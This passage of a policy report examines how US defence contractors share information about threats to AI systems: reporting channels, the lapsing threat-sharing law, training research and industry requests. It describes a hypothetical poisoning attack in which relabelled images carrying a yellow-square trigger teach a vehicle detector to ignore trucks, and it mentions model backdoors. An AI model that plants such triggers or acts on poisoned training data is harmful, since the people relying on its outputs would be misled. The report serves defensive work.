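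Gold Eagle could help protect the brigade's summary tool by speeding up the repair of a flaw in its text-extraction program. It would be little use against a backdoor in the tool's model, because nobody has a patch to distribute for that. It also does not replace incident reporting, as the law firm Wiley stresses in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), so a company under attack still has to report the attack through another channel.

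| Channel | What it handles | Who can take part | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | Attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them | Any company | In use since January 2025; no public count of reports |
| MITRE's AI incident sharing | Anonymised AI incidents | Anyone can submit; members receive | Open since October 2024 |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Threats to AI security | Undecided | No sign that it has opened |
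| DoD Cyber Crime Center's exchange | Attacks on contractors' networks | Contractors with covered defence information | Running since 2008 |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Advice on securing AI | Anyone can read the published guides | Running since 2023 |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI | AI developers and critical infrastructure companies | Launched in July 2026 |

### The law that protects companies when they share

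The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information. If a company follows the law's rules, its report is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, regulators cannot use it for enforcement, and the company keeps its legal privilege and its rights in proprietary information. The law also shields companies from some lawsuits and lets competitors cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law.

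Under the law, the Department of Homeland Security increased the number of unclassified indicators and defensive measures it shared with private organisations from 300,000 in 2017 to 12 million in 2020, according to WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025). These figures measure only volume, and one warning about a poisoned dataset could be more useful than a million suspicious web addresses.

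The protection covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and CISA acknowledges that AI information must fit one of those definitions to qualify. The definitions probably cover a list of files that an intruder altered, but not a report that labellers mistook snow-covered trucks for rocks, because that mistake involved no attack. The law therefore gives companies the least protection for sharing information about accidental failures, which other AI developers could also learn from.

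Lawyers also describe differently whether the law protects companies that use defensive measures, which matters for Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* includes the use of defensive measures among the activities with liability protection. WilmerHale writes that the law protects companies that monitor networks but not those that operate defensive measures. If a company installed a filter from a sharing programme and the filter blocked a genuine warning, the outcome of a lawsuit could depend on which description is correct.

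The law is also temporary. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026. Congress then renewed it retroactively in an act that President Trump signed on 3 February (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026)). In September another stopgap extended it until 11 December 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026)).

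The House defence bill would extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 and add a definition of AI to it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that section of the bill. Banks and utilities are among the industries behind the request (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law and says any long renewal must include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

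The effect of another lapse is hard to predict. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had little effect on actual sharing. But companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law within weeks, so they may have carried on as usual. They would probably be more cautious about sharing if the law expired permanently. The business associations told House leaders that the administration considered Gold Eagle dependent on the law's protections.

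### One report about poisoned data

A report about the labelling company's 300 altered images can stall even if the law stays in force. Suppose an intruder has relabelled trucks with a yellow square on the roof as empty road, so that a detector trained on the images will learn to ignore such trucks. The company decides to use CISA's playbook.

1. A labeller sees a truck marked as empty road. She corrects it and moves on, unless someone has taught her that the same error in many images may be sabotage.
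2. Her manager asks a lawyer whether the company may report it. The footage belongs to a customer, and the contract forbids disclosure, so the company waits for the customer's permission.
3. The company fills in the checklist. It can list the altered files but not the models that learned from them, because its customers do not tell it what they train. CISA accepts incomplete reports.
4. CISA's analysts try to confirm the problem. If the company may not send the images themselves, the analysts have only its description and the files' digital fingerprints, and may have to treat the report as unconfirmed.
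5. CISA removes the company's name before it warns others. So few companies label military drone footage that the description alone may identify it. If the company fears this and marks the report red, CISA can't pass it on.
6. A developer receives the warning and searches its own data for the fingerprints. If it resized the images before training, none will match, because changing a single pixel produces a different fingerprint. It also needs records that show which of its models learned from the files.

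If each of the six steps has an 80 percent chance of success, a report has about a 26 percent chance of reaching a developer that can act on it (0.8⁶). Perfecting one step raises that only to about 33 percent, so a better form or a stronger law will achieve little if the other steps stay as they are.

The company could avoid several steps by warning its own customers directly, since they already have the files and the warning would reveal no new footage. But it would still need CISA or another channel to reach other labelling companies whose systems the same intruder may have entered.

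### What training achieves

That report depended first on a labeller recognising what she was looking at. In June 2025 a House subcommittee proposed teaching such skills in the Department's mandatory annual cybersecurity course. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838* describes the section, then numbered 1512, as adding content on the "unique challenges" of AI. The proposal appears to have become law in December 2025 as section 1515 of the final defence act, whose section 1512 instead requires an AI security policy.

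The Department's course will not reach most employees of its suppliers. SP 800-171 already requires contractors to teach their staff about security risks, but a course that covers passwords and never mentions AI can meet that requirement. A subcontractor that handles no CUI may not have to provide this training.

Research on phishing gives reason to doubt that an extra lesson would change much. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They tested the employees with ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees in the trained groups who fell for one saw a training page, which varied by group, while a control group received no training. On average, the trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less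 often than the control group.

The annual course did no better. Employees took it at different times of year, so the researchers could compare those who had just finished it with those who had taken it months earlier, and they found no significant relationship between recent training and the chance of failing. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

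A small drop in the rate at which employees click on phishing emails does little to protect a company, because an intruder needs only one employee to click. Suppose a machine shop has 20 employees, each with a 12 percent chance of clicking on a particular email. If they act independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 92 percent (1 − 0.88²⁰). Training that lowers each employee's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces this to about 89 percent.

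Some evidence does suggest that training can help. *School of Phish* (Kumaraguru et al., 2009) tested 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University and found that those who had been trained were still less likely to fall for a phishing email four weeks later. In the San Diego experiment, employees who completed an interactive lesson were also less likely to fail later tests. But people who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with, and most of the San Diego employees spent a minute or less on the training page.

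Spotting a failed AI system is a different skill from spotting a false email. The labeller has time to examine each image and compare it with others, so she may learn more from a lesson than a nurse who reads email between patients. The brigade's staff have a harder task, because a summary that leaves out a report looks normal. The 1.7 points are a good reason to measure the effect of AI training before relying on it, but given these differences they are not a forecast of that effect.

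Asking staff to report suspicious emails has worked better than training them to resist phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training pages did not make the employees more resistant to phishing and may have made them less so. The researchers also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees kept using it throughout the study, and their reports quickly revealed new phishing campaigns.

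Having more employees makes it more likely that someone will report a suspicious email. If each of 20 employees has only a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). The company can therefore learn of the email without every employee being alert, as long as someone reads the reports.

A similar button in the brigade's tool could save the details that investigators need, so a sergeant who thought a summary looked odd would only have to press it. Reporting a problem would then take much less effort, but omissions that nobody notices would still go unreported. To find out how common those are, the brigade could remove a report from the summary during an exercise and count how many staff realise that something is missing.

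### Small suppliers and the industry's requests

George Mason University's *Our Government Contracting Industrial Base Is on the Front Lines* points out that makers of small components and young software companies are experts in building products, but securing those products against a foreign state is not their top priority. The essay recommends a federal service that would monitor small suppliers' networks and help them prepare for CMMC assessments at low cost. It also asks for simple playbooks that suppliers at every level could follow, and for the Department's auditors to confirm that contractors may charge for reasonable security costs.

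Some of this help already exists. The National Security Agency has offered companies with Department of Defense contracts a free service that blocks connections to known malicious web addresses, along with scans of their internet-facing systems and threat warnings. Federally supported advice centres called APEX Accelerators help small firms with government contracts, including the security requirements. These services protect ordinary networks, so a two-person company that makes a vehicle detector could use all of them and still have nobody to check its training data.

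In July 2026 the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, set out what it wants from Washington in Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). The paper is based on a presentation by JR Williamson, the alliance's chairman and the security chief of Leidos, the large contractor that took over the Air Force's Cloud One platform. It makes five main requests:

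- an executive order that creates a national framework for AI security risks;
- security standards for AI at cleared contractors, phased in through the annual defence acts;
- a certification for AI systems similar to CMMC;
- a clearinghouse where companies can share threats to AI systems and ways of dealing with them;
- clearer rules on exporting AI that has both civilian and military uses.

The paper ranks AI agents that use other programs as the greatest of eight risks, because they can act on a wrong answer. It ranks regulation last. The ranking reflects the industry's judgement, and the paper gives no measurements to support it.

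The clearinghouse request is the most relevant to sharing. The alliance wants the clearinghouse to give useful information back to companies and shield victims from further harm. Gold Eagle, which the alliance describes as the request "taking real shape", meets only part of it. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, but the alliance also asked for information on threats, detection methods and remedies concerning AI agents and the connections between models and other programs. CISA's playbook comes closer to covering these, although it is a set of instructions and not a new service.

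The alliance also warns that small suppliers can't afford to defend themselves continuously with the most advanced models, while state-backed attackers can use the same models against them. "Nobody in Congress is talking about this," it claims. The Senate's proposed grants for CMMC assessments show that Congress has discussed small suppliers' security costs, though not the cost of AI defences. The price of AI security work is also less clear than the alliance implies, since Claroty's researchers paid only $6 to reproduce published flaws in a refrigeration controller. A machine shop might be able to afford a scan at that price but have nobody who could fix the flaws it found.

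Several of the requests would benefit the alliance's own members. The paper mentions loans, tax credits and liability protection for companies that can demonstrate good security. Leidos could also pay for a new certification more easily than a twenty-person subcontractor could. The alliance is asking for more than lighter rules, though. Its board questioned whether CMMC had improved security at all, and the alliance wants any new scheme to measure results from the start.

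It will be difficult to measure results by counting breaches. Suppose the government gave 500 small suppliers a shared security service and compared them with 500 without it. At a breach rate of 2 percent a year, the group without the service would have about ten breaches. If the service halved the risk, the group with it would have about five, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The government would learn more in the first year by measuring how long suppliers in each group take to fix a known flaw, or how many notice a few wrong labels that testers have placed in a practice dataset.
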